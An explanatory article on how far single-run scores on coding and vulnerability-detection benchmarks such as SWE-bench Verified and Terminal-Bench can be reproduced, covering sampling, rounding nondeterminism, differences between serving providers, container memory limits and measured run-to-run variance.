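# How reproducible are single-run benchmark scores for code generation and vulnerability detection?

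## What does a single-run score on a coding or security benchmark report?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for grading attempts at them. AI developers use coding benchmarks to measure how well a large language model writes or repairs software, and security benchmarks to measure how well it finds vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. They usually report the result as one percentage from a single run, in which the system attempts each task once. These percentages appear in research papers, model announcements and public leaderboards, and people choose between models based on differences of two or three points.

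A language model's output is partly random, so a second run may give a different score. The score can also change with the instructions, the software around the model, and the grading. Readers need to know how the first run was done to judge whether a second would give a similar score.

### From an issue to a score

SWE-bench Verified is the coding benchmark researchers have used most for this kind of question. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its parent benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the candidates in which at least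 one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

Some of these turned out to be unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks, three people to a task, for vague descriptions and for tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three raised a serious objection, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. It has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because the material had appeared in models' training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*).

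One of the 500 tasks, django-9296, takes its number from a pull request to Django, a framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages. In *Paginator just implement the \_\_iter\_\_ function*, a ticket on Django's issue tracker, mlhamel complained that a program had to use a list of page numbers to go through all the pages, and suggested a three-line method (a function that belongs to a class) that would let it loop over the Paginator directly, one page at a time.

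Django's developers turned this down at first and accepted it some nine years later.

The system under test gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the pull request, but not the human solution or the tests (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The system is an agent, which combines a model and a scaffold and works over many steps. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls what information it receives. On the Django task, the model might issue a command to search the code for the word "Paginator". The scaffold runs the search and returns the output to the model, which issues another command, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. The full record of text, commands and outputs is called the trajectory. The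 grader receives only the resulting patch, the set of lines that the agent added or removed.

In Jimenez and colleagues' procedure, the grader restores the old code, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the grader tries an automatic repair, and if that fails too, the attempt scores zero. The score depends on two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human solution, so they check whether the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human solution, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The median task in the original SWE-bench has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

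A fail-to-pass test can be very short. Another issue in the benchmark reports that `kernS`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy, crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test runs `kernS` on that expression and checks the answer.

Every test in both groups has to pass, and there is no partial credit. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show two attempts at the Django task by the same agent with the same settings. In one attempt the agent found the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's Python syntax. In the other it put the method where it belonged. The first attempt counts as 0 and the second as 1, and the score has no room for how near the first one came. Since the benchmark has 500 tasks, each 0 or 1 is worth 0.2 percentage points of the total. (A percentage point is the unit for a difference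 between two percentages: from 70% to 73% is 3 points.)

### Shorter and longer coding tasks

In an older format, the model writes a single function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. The model sees the function's name, its inputs and a short description. In one problem, the function must sum the odd elements in even positions of a list, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. In the standard format, the model writes the body of the function in one go, without tools and without seeing whether it works. The grader then runs the function against a set of tests, 7.7 per problem on average. Chen and colleagues preferred tests to a comparison with a model answer because correct programs can look very different from one another. SWE-bench also grades by tests, but each attempt is a long sequence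 of commands and decisions rather than a few lines of code.

Terminal-Bench uses even longer tasks. Its agent works at the command line and may have to compile code, train a model or configure a mail server. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a container (an isolated, disposable computer environment), a set of tests and a reference solution. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) names twenty of the tasks, from cobol-modernization (rated easy in the benchmark) to fix-ocaml-gc (rated hard). With the official scaffold, which *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses unaltered, the model sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open for the whole attempt.

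The tests check the state of the container after the agent finishes, rather than a submitted patch, and the score is again the share of tasks solved. With 89 tasks, each task is worth 1.1 percentage points, more than five times as much as in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that each score on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard is for a specific combination of model and agent software, and is generally an average over several runs of the full set. SWE-bench Verified scores in papers and model announcements more often come from a single run.

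### Three formats for security tasks

In the simplest type of security benchmark, the model receives a piece of code, often one function, and classifies it as vulnerable or safe. The grader compares the answer with a label in the data set. That label often comes from the project's history, where the code before a security fix counts as vulnerable and the code after it as safe. The grader doesn't run the code, so a wrong label goes unnoticed unless somebody reads the code.

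The percentage of correct answers is a poor score when vulnerable code is rare. If 5 functions in 100 are vulnerable, a model that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time and finds nothing. Researchers therefore report recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that the model finds, and precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

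F1 is low whenever precision or recall is very low, which is not true of a plain average. Still, F1 depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the data. If half the functions are vulnerable, a model that labels every function "vulnerable" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones.

Searching a whole codebase for vulnerabilities is closer to what a security engineer does. The system returns a list of findings, each giving a vulnerability type and a location in the code, and the grader compares the list with the project's recorded vulnerabilities. If there are 20 recorded vulnerabilities and the system reports 25 findings, 10 of which match different recorded vulnerabilities, recall is 10/20 = 0.5, precision is 10/25 = 0.4 and F1 is 0.44.

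These figures depend on how close a match the benchmark's makers chose to require (the same file, the same function or the same line) and whether they require the type of flaw to match too. They also have to decide how to score a finding that matches nothing on record, which may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had noticed. Counting all such findings as wrong understates precision if any are real, but checking them by hand takes an expert's time.

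Precision divides the number of correct findings by the total number the system reports, which can change from run to run, whereas a coding benchmark divides by the same number of tasks every time. Two runs can report the same 10 correct findings but differ in precision because one also reported more false alarms.

A reproduction task starts from a known flaw. The system gets the vulnerable program, usually with a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The grader runs that input on the vulnerable version and, in stricter designs, on the repaired version too. The attempt succeeds if the vulnerable version crashes and the repaired version, if tested, does not. As in SWE-bench, each task is graded pass or fail by running code, so benchmarks report the share of flaws reproduced rather than recall and precision.

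### From attempts to probabilities

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the natural measure is the probability of success. pass@1 is the probability that a system solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits situations in which someone can tell good attempts from bad ones, such as a programmer with a thorough set of tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, added pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. pass^k suits an airline's booking agent, which gets no second try with the same customer and so needs to get the same request right every time.

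To estimate these quantities, an evaluator makes m attempts at each task and counts the successes, c. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For a single task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

and the benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. The reasoning behind both is to draw k of the m attempts at random. The first formula gives the chance that the draw contains at least one success, and the second the chance that it contains nothing else.

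If a task has m = 10 attempts and c = 7 successes, there are 120 ways to choose k = 3 of the attempts. Only one of these choices consists entirely of failures, because there are only three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120 = 0.992. Thirty-five consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 35/120 = 0.292. The task's pass@1 is 0.7, well below its pass@3 and well above its pass^3.

Skipping the counting and computing pass@3 as 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 and pass^3 as 0.7³ = 0.343 gives biased estimates. On average, this method makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high, because the 0.7 is itself an estimate from ten attempts and raising an uncertain number to a power distorts the average. Chen and colleagues warn of this bias for pass@k.

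In a single run, m = 1, so for each task both c and the estimate of pass@1 are either 0 or 1. A task that the agent would solve seven times in ten counts as 0 or 1 rather than 0.7. The single-run score is correct on average, and much of the random variation averages out over hundreds of tasks, but some remains. Bjarnason and colleagues saw scores on SWE-bench Verified move by a few points between identical runs. The formulas cannot be used for k = 2 or more, because they need at least k attempts at each task.

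Systems with the same pass@1 can differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while a second has an even chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. For the first agent, pass@3 and pass^3 are also 0.5, and its score would be exactly 50% in every run. For the second, pass@3 is 0.875 and pass^3 is 0.125, and its score would vary around 50%, so one run of each agent could easily produce the same score.

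Readers often cannot tell how many runs a pass@1 score is based on, and Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely report the number. A single run is a common default. For example, Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified* documents a default of one pass over the tasks (one "epoch") for its public evaluation code.

### Three ways to measure again

The narrowest test of a score is whether the same team gets it again with the same setup. Any difference between runs then comes from randomness in the model, the computers that serve it or the environment where the agent works.

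A second question is whether another team gets the same result with the same setup. This requires a long description of the setup, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows. Epoch AI tells the model about the issue, the tools and its token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and tells it not to change the tests. It provides a command line and two tools for editing files. It stops an attempt after 2 million tokens of new input and output or 20 million tokens of re-read text. The container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history from it so that the agent cannot look up the human solution. It also excludes 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, leaving 484. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold,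 environments and token limits, so its scores from before and after that change come from different setups.

Princeton University's HAL leaderboard treats these two questions separately. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the number of runs in one column, shows the lowest and highest scores when there are several runs, and marks the results that the HAL team has reproduced.

A third question is whether the result holds with a different setup, such as a reworded prompt or another scaffold. A different score here does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake, because the score is for the whole agent, which includes the scaffold. The main leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified accepts anything from a simple loop around a model to systems that make several attempts at a task and review them before submitting one patch. The site has a separate "bash only" board for comparing the models themselves.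 A claim that one model is better at coding than another requires knowing whether the result holds across setups, even when the published evidence is a single run with a single scaffold.

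## Why do runs meant to be identical give different results?

Two runs with the same model, prompt and settings can differ because of how the software picks each token, the arithmetic behind that choice, the service that hosts the model, or the container where an agent works. An evaluator can remove some of this variation, with trade-offs, but the rest depends on servers that the evaluator doesn't control.

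### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. At temperature T, a token with score z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and gives the longer text back to the model for the next step.

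Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 69%, and lowering it to 0.2 raises it to 88%. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, which is called greedy decoding.

Above temperature 0, two runs differ because they use different random draws. Fixing the seed, the number that determines a random number generator's sequence, repeats a run only if each request gets the same draws from that sequence and the token probabilities are also the same. Ordinary serving software guarantees neither, and some providers don't let customers set a seed.

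Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness in a model's output, but some models don't allow it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, had to leave the temperature out of its requests to some reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) because those models do not accept 0. Where evaluators can use temperature 0, the text can still change between runs.

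### Rounding errors at temperature 0

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports the results of sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

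The differences begin with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps fewer than three decimal digits, and they add up thousands of products at every step. A different order of addition therefore gives slightly different scores for the tokens.

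Sources disagree about why the order of addition changes between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores and may add their results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits every time, and a language model normally generates text without any operations whose result depends on which core finishes first.

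A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch to make good use of the GPU, and the size of the batch varies from moment to moment. The GPU's programs, called kernels, divide their work according to that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor has whole sums to work on, so it adds the same four numbers from left to right. The order of addition affects the rounding errors, so the errors in one customer's request depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

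On this account, the server is deterministic only in the sense that an identical batch would give identical output. Customers cannot see or choose the other requests in the batch, so they cannot rely on this to reproduce a result.

Most rounding errors don't change the text, because the most likely token's lead is too large for them to reverse. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the errors barely alter probabilities close to 0 or 1 and matter most for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Yuan and colleagues show a typical case in which the most likely token changed. The model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another.

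After one such flip, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to generate 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one request at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But once they differed, the next mismatch usually followed almost immediately.

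### How far rounding moves a coding score

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which were reasoning models. They ran each model at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The tasks included LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the standard deviation of each score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for BF16 and for FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

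| Model | Easy, BF16 | Easy, FP32 | Medium, BF16 | Medium, FP32 | Hard, BF16 | Hard, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 1.67 | 0.37 | 2.28 | 0.44 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 2.31 | 0.29 | 2.08 | 0.78 | 2.15 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0 |

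In BF16, the coding scores typically moved by between 0.4 and 2.3 points. Other papers tend to repeat the figure of 9% from this study, but it comes from AIME'24, a mathematics test with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so it is a poor guide to a coding benchmark with hundreds of tasks. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that the effect grows with the difficulty of the problems. The table doesn't really support this, because in BF16 the figure for all four models is lower on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

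The reasoning models were less stable because their answers diverged early and varied widely in length. In BF16, each of them produced at least two different texts for every LiveCodeBench problem across the 12 configurations, with the first difference appearing after 32 to 48 tokens on average. The standard deviation of answer length for a given problem averaged roughly 4,700 to 8,900 tokens, against fewer than 80 for the other two models. A long answer can therefore finish in one configuration and hit the length limit in another.

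But different code can still get the same score. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write code repeatedly at temperature 0 and got 6 to 11 distinct versions per experiment. The versions differed in things like variable names and comments, and the paper reports that all of them were correct. Variation in the text changes the score only on tasks that the model sometimes gets wrong.

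It is also unclear whether grades vary independently from task to task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) ran models three times at temperature 0 and found that scores varied as if the test had far fewer questions than it did. The paper attributes this to the server's batching or number format shifting whole groups of answers together within a run. Three runs per model give only a rough idea of the spread, but if this explanation is right, adding tasks to a benchmark would reduce the variation in its scores more slowly than if grades varied independently.

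An experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives little sign that, at temperatures above 0, rounding makes scores noticeably less stable than sampling already makes them, although they argue that it adds to the variation. They averaged AIME'24 scores over 64 sampled runs in each of six configurations. For the two reasoning models in BF16, the averages had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.9 points. Random sampling alone could account for about that much. A single attempt at a task with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). If this averages 0.1 over the 30 problems, the mean of 64 runs has a standard deviation of √(0.1 / (30 × 64)) = 0.7 points. In FP32, where rounding should hardly matter, the standard deviations were 0.7 and 0.5 points.

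### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab proposes to fix this with batch-invariant kernels, which add up a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. The three operations that need new kernels are normalisation, matrix multiplication, and attention, which combines information from the earlier text. For the first two, the easiest solution is to always divide the work in the same way, even when another way would be faster.

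Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums run over all the preceding text. Standard kernels split a long sum into however many pieces keep the GPU busy, so 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the length of each piece instead, so the same 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

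Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels. An improved attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) added the method to another serving program, SGLang, with an average slowdown of 34%.

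Later measurements under other loads show larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% on larger models. Both teams were proposing an alternative, which gave them a reason to look for cases where the original method does badly, but these cases are realistic for a commercial server.

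Gond and colleagues' alternative generates text with the fast kernels and then recomputes it in blocks of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of their requests needed no correction. Zhao and colleagues also keep the fast kernels but always give them a batch of the same size, filling empty places with dummy entries. They process each prompt separately before its answer joins the batch. This produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels.

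Batch invariance may also be slowing models down less than it used to. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its own model, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead", and *Detent* (2026) claims "near-stock speed" in its title. Evaluators who run open models themselves can already turn on batch invariance in vLLM. According to vLLM's *Batch invariance* page, the setting works on a range of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips.

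Batch invariance doesn't help if the hardware changes. Large models often need several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a sum before the system combines the parts, so using four GPUs instead of two changes the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, found that changing only the number of GPUs moved a small model's accuracy on AIME'24 by more than 4 points, equivalent to little more than one problem. They solve this by adding the parts in a tree order that stays the same for any number of GPUs they tested. They expect the problem to be much worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, because a tiny rounding error can change which parts a token goes to.

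The type of GPU can also change the results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven matrix multiplications on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With standard 32-bit kernels, none gave bit-identical results on all three. With kernels that fix the order of addition, all seven did, although these kernels do not cover attention and some other parts of the model.

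Yuan and colleagues instead make the rounding errors smaller. Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time that a model needs. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores most of the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the output text differed across configurations for fewer than 3.4% of the problems in their test, so changed tokens are rare but still possible.

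Sometimes the cause is an unnoticed change in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for the Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date, so the prompts changed when a test ran past midnight. This alone raised the share of prompts with different answers on different GPUs by as much as 37.6 percentage points. The effect looked like a hardware problem until they kept the date constant.

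A perfectly repeatable run produces the same score every time, but that score is still based on one attempt at each task, and a trivial change to the prompt could lead to different attempts and a different score. Repeating the run therefore can't show how lucky the first result was. SGLang's method can also repeat a run at a temperature above 0, given the seed. This lets an evaluator run the benchmark with ten seeds to measure the spread, and someone else with the same setup can reproduce each run.

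### Why long tasks magnify small differences

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe two customers who repeated a security scan and got a different number of findings, although neither the code nor the model had changed. The paper explains the difference with a simple bound that applies to any long task.

Suppose that an attempt consists of L decisions, and that as long as two runs have agreed so far, they make the same next decision with probability at most k. The chance that they agree on the first decision is at most k, on the first two at most k × k, and on all of them at most

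k^L

If two runs have a probability of k = 0.999 of agreeing at each decision, the probability that they agree on all L = 1,000 decisions is 0.37, so they will differ somewhere more often than not. Over 5,000 decisions, the probability of full agreement drops to 0.007.

A per-token agreement probability of k = 0.999 is hard to reach when tokens are sampled randomly. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, two independent draws agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and ten such choices all agree with probability 0.14. For k to reach 0.999, the likelier token needs a probability of about 99.95%.

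Noumi and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of decisions has a "categorically larger effect" than lowering the temperature, but the formula does not support this. When k is close to 1, k^L is approximately exp(−L(1 − k)), which depends only on the product of the number of decisions and the chance of disagreement at each. Halving either factor raises k^L from 0.37 to about 0.61. Their practical advice can still be sound, since a fixed rule that sorts files before the model sees them removes a whole set of decisions from the model and adds very little overhead.

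The bound concerns complete agreement, and two different trajectories can both end in a correct patch. But a small difference has more ways to grow in an agent's run than in a single answer. If the agent searches for a different word, it gets different results and may open another file, and its later steps all build on that. Bjarnason and colleagues found that trajectories on SWE-bench Verified often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

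### The same model from different providers

Most evaluators use large models through a provider's API instead of running them on their own computers. The provider chooses the hardware, batching and serving software. An open model may be available from a dozen providers, all nominally offering the same thing.

Epoch AI tested whether a model's score depends on the provider serving it by running several open models, including GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 235B and GLM-4.6, through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Everything except the provider stayed the same, and each score was an average over four runs. Epoch AI also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the model played both the agent and the customer. On GPQA-Diamond, every model's score varied between providers, some more than others.

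Many of the differences came from failed or incomplete responses rather than from how well the model could answer. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived in a short time. Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they reached the length limit. Several enforced a lower length limit than they advertised, and a few answers ran past the ten-minute timeout.

One fault involved GPT-OSS, which lets users choose among three levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI sent its requests to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, but the chosen level did not reach Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels. If Epoch AI had tested only one level, the result would not have revealed the mistake.

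Refusals and timeouts depend on traffic, so they can change from one run to the next, and an evaluator will see them in the error log. A low length limit or a lost setting shifts every run's score by a similar amount, so ten runs through a provider with either fault could give similar but inaccurate scores for the model.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these gaps. First, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong answers, which it does not normally do for the scores on its website. This is suitable for testing providers, but it exaggerates how much their errors would affect a careful evaluation. Second, GPQA-Diamond is small, so its scores vary between runs. In a related test with GPT-OSS, average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and Epoch AI saw as much variation even when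 it changed nothing. The logged errors are therefore stronger evidence than a gap of a few points between two providers.

Providers had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the longer-established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that bugs are common just after a model's release and disappear over time, but independent evaluators most want to publish a score in that early period. They can compare a provider with the developer's own API, but they may not want to send a private benchmark's questions to the developer.

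Even with a single provider, the choice of interface can change scores. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that using one of its two interfaces instead of the other improved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 3%. MiniMax, another developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use for every model.

### Memory limits and crashed containers

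The computing environment an agent runs in can also affect its score. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of container problems. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, traces the mismatch to how the company's system enforced memory limits.

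Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Container software has one setting for the amount it reserves for a container and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a program lost its container if it exceeded the recommended memory even for a moment. The leaderboard used a different provider, which allowed temporary excesses.

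Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% of tasks at 1x to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount (3x) and 0.5% without a limit.

However, the differences in scores between 1x and 3x were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.40, meaning differences at least this large would occur 40% of the time if the setting had no effect). Most of the attempts that crashed at 1x were not heading toward a correct solution anyway, so preventing those crashes did little to raise scores.

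Above 3x, the errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes cannot explain all of that gain. With more memory, the agent could succeed with approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In total, the score rose by 6 points from 1x to no limit (p < 0.01), or about five of the 89 tasks.

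One task, bn-fit-modify, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which AI model scores better on the task.

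Someone who repeated the test with Anthropic's strict settings would therefore keep getting the lower score, so the 6 points are not random noise in the usual sense. The gap would appear only when another evaluator used more generous settings, and without a description of both setups it would look like a difference between models. Scores under the same strict settings also vary somewhat at random, because a brief peak in memory use can end one attempt and fall just short of ending the next.

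The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. On SWE-bench, Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by only 1.54 points. The small increase makes sense because correcting a few lines in an existing project usually takes less memory than compiling a large program.

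Anthropic also noticed that success rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. It did not measure this, so the observation only justifies spreading runs over several days. Anthropic mainly recommends that benchmarks specify both the reserved amount and the shutdown limit for every task, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores are about the same at either. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of 3x met that condition. Until benchmarks standardise these settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

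The maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted the method for version 4.0. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, ran the calibration experiments, which gave agents far more processing power, memory and time than they should need. The maintainers then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed their own output limit.

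Scores may also depend on the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. The maintainers had not turned on an option that allows longer outputs, which they say might have helped.

They also changed how they number versions. A change to the agent's resources now raises the first number, as a change to the tasks does, which means evaluators need to rerun their agents. A change to the grader alone raises the second number, and evaluators only need to regrade their existing attempts.

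## How much do coding scores change from run to run?

In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023), Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT each of 829 programming problems five times. For 48% of the HumanEval problems, there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output. On two other benchmarks, the shares were 51% and 76%.

Differences between individual programs can cancel out in a benchmark's total. Bjarnason and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified 120 times to measure how much an agent's score still varies.

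### Ten runs each for six agents

The researchers combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a 123-billion-parameter coding model. The researchers wrote the first scaffold, nano-agent, themselves, so none of the models had seen it in training. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model. Each of the six agents ran ten times at the temperature its model's developer recommends and ten times at temperature 0. With 500 tasks per run, that gave 60,000 trajectories.

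The table shows the mean percentage of tasks solved over ten runs, along with the run-to-run standard deviation (SD) and the gap between the best and worst runs, both in percentage points.

| Agent | Recommended temperature: mean | SD | Gap | Temperature 0: mean | SD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
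| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature 0 had the widest gap, scoring 60.6% in one run and 66.6% in another, a difference of 30 tasks. The gap between the best and worst runs tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation generalizes better to other cases. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

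Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was higher for four agents and the same for the other two. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is only accurate to within about a quarter of its value, so some of these increases may be chance. DeepSWE-preview also scored lower at temperature 0, by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability could get a much lower score that varies just as much.

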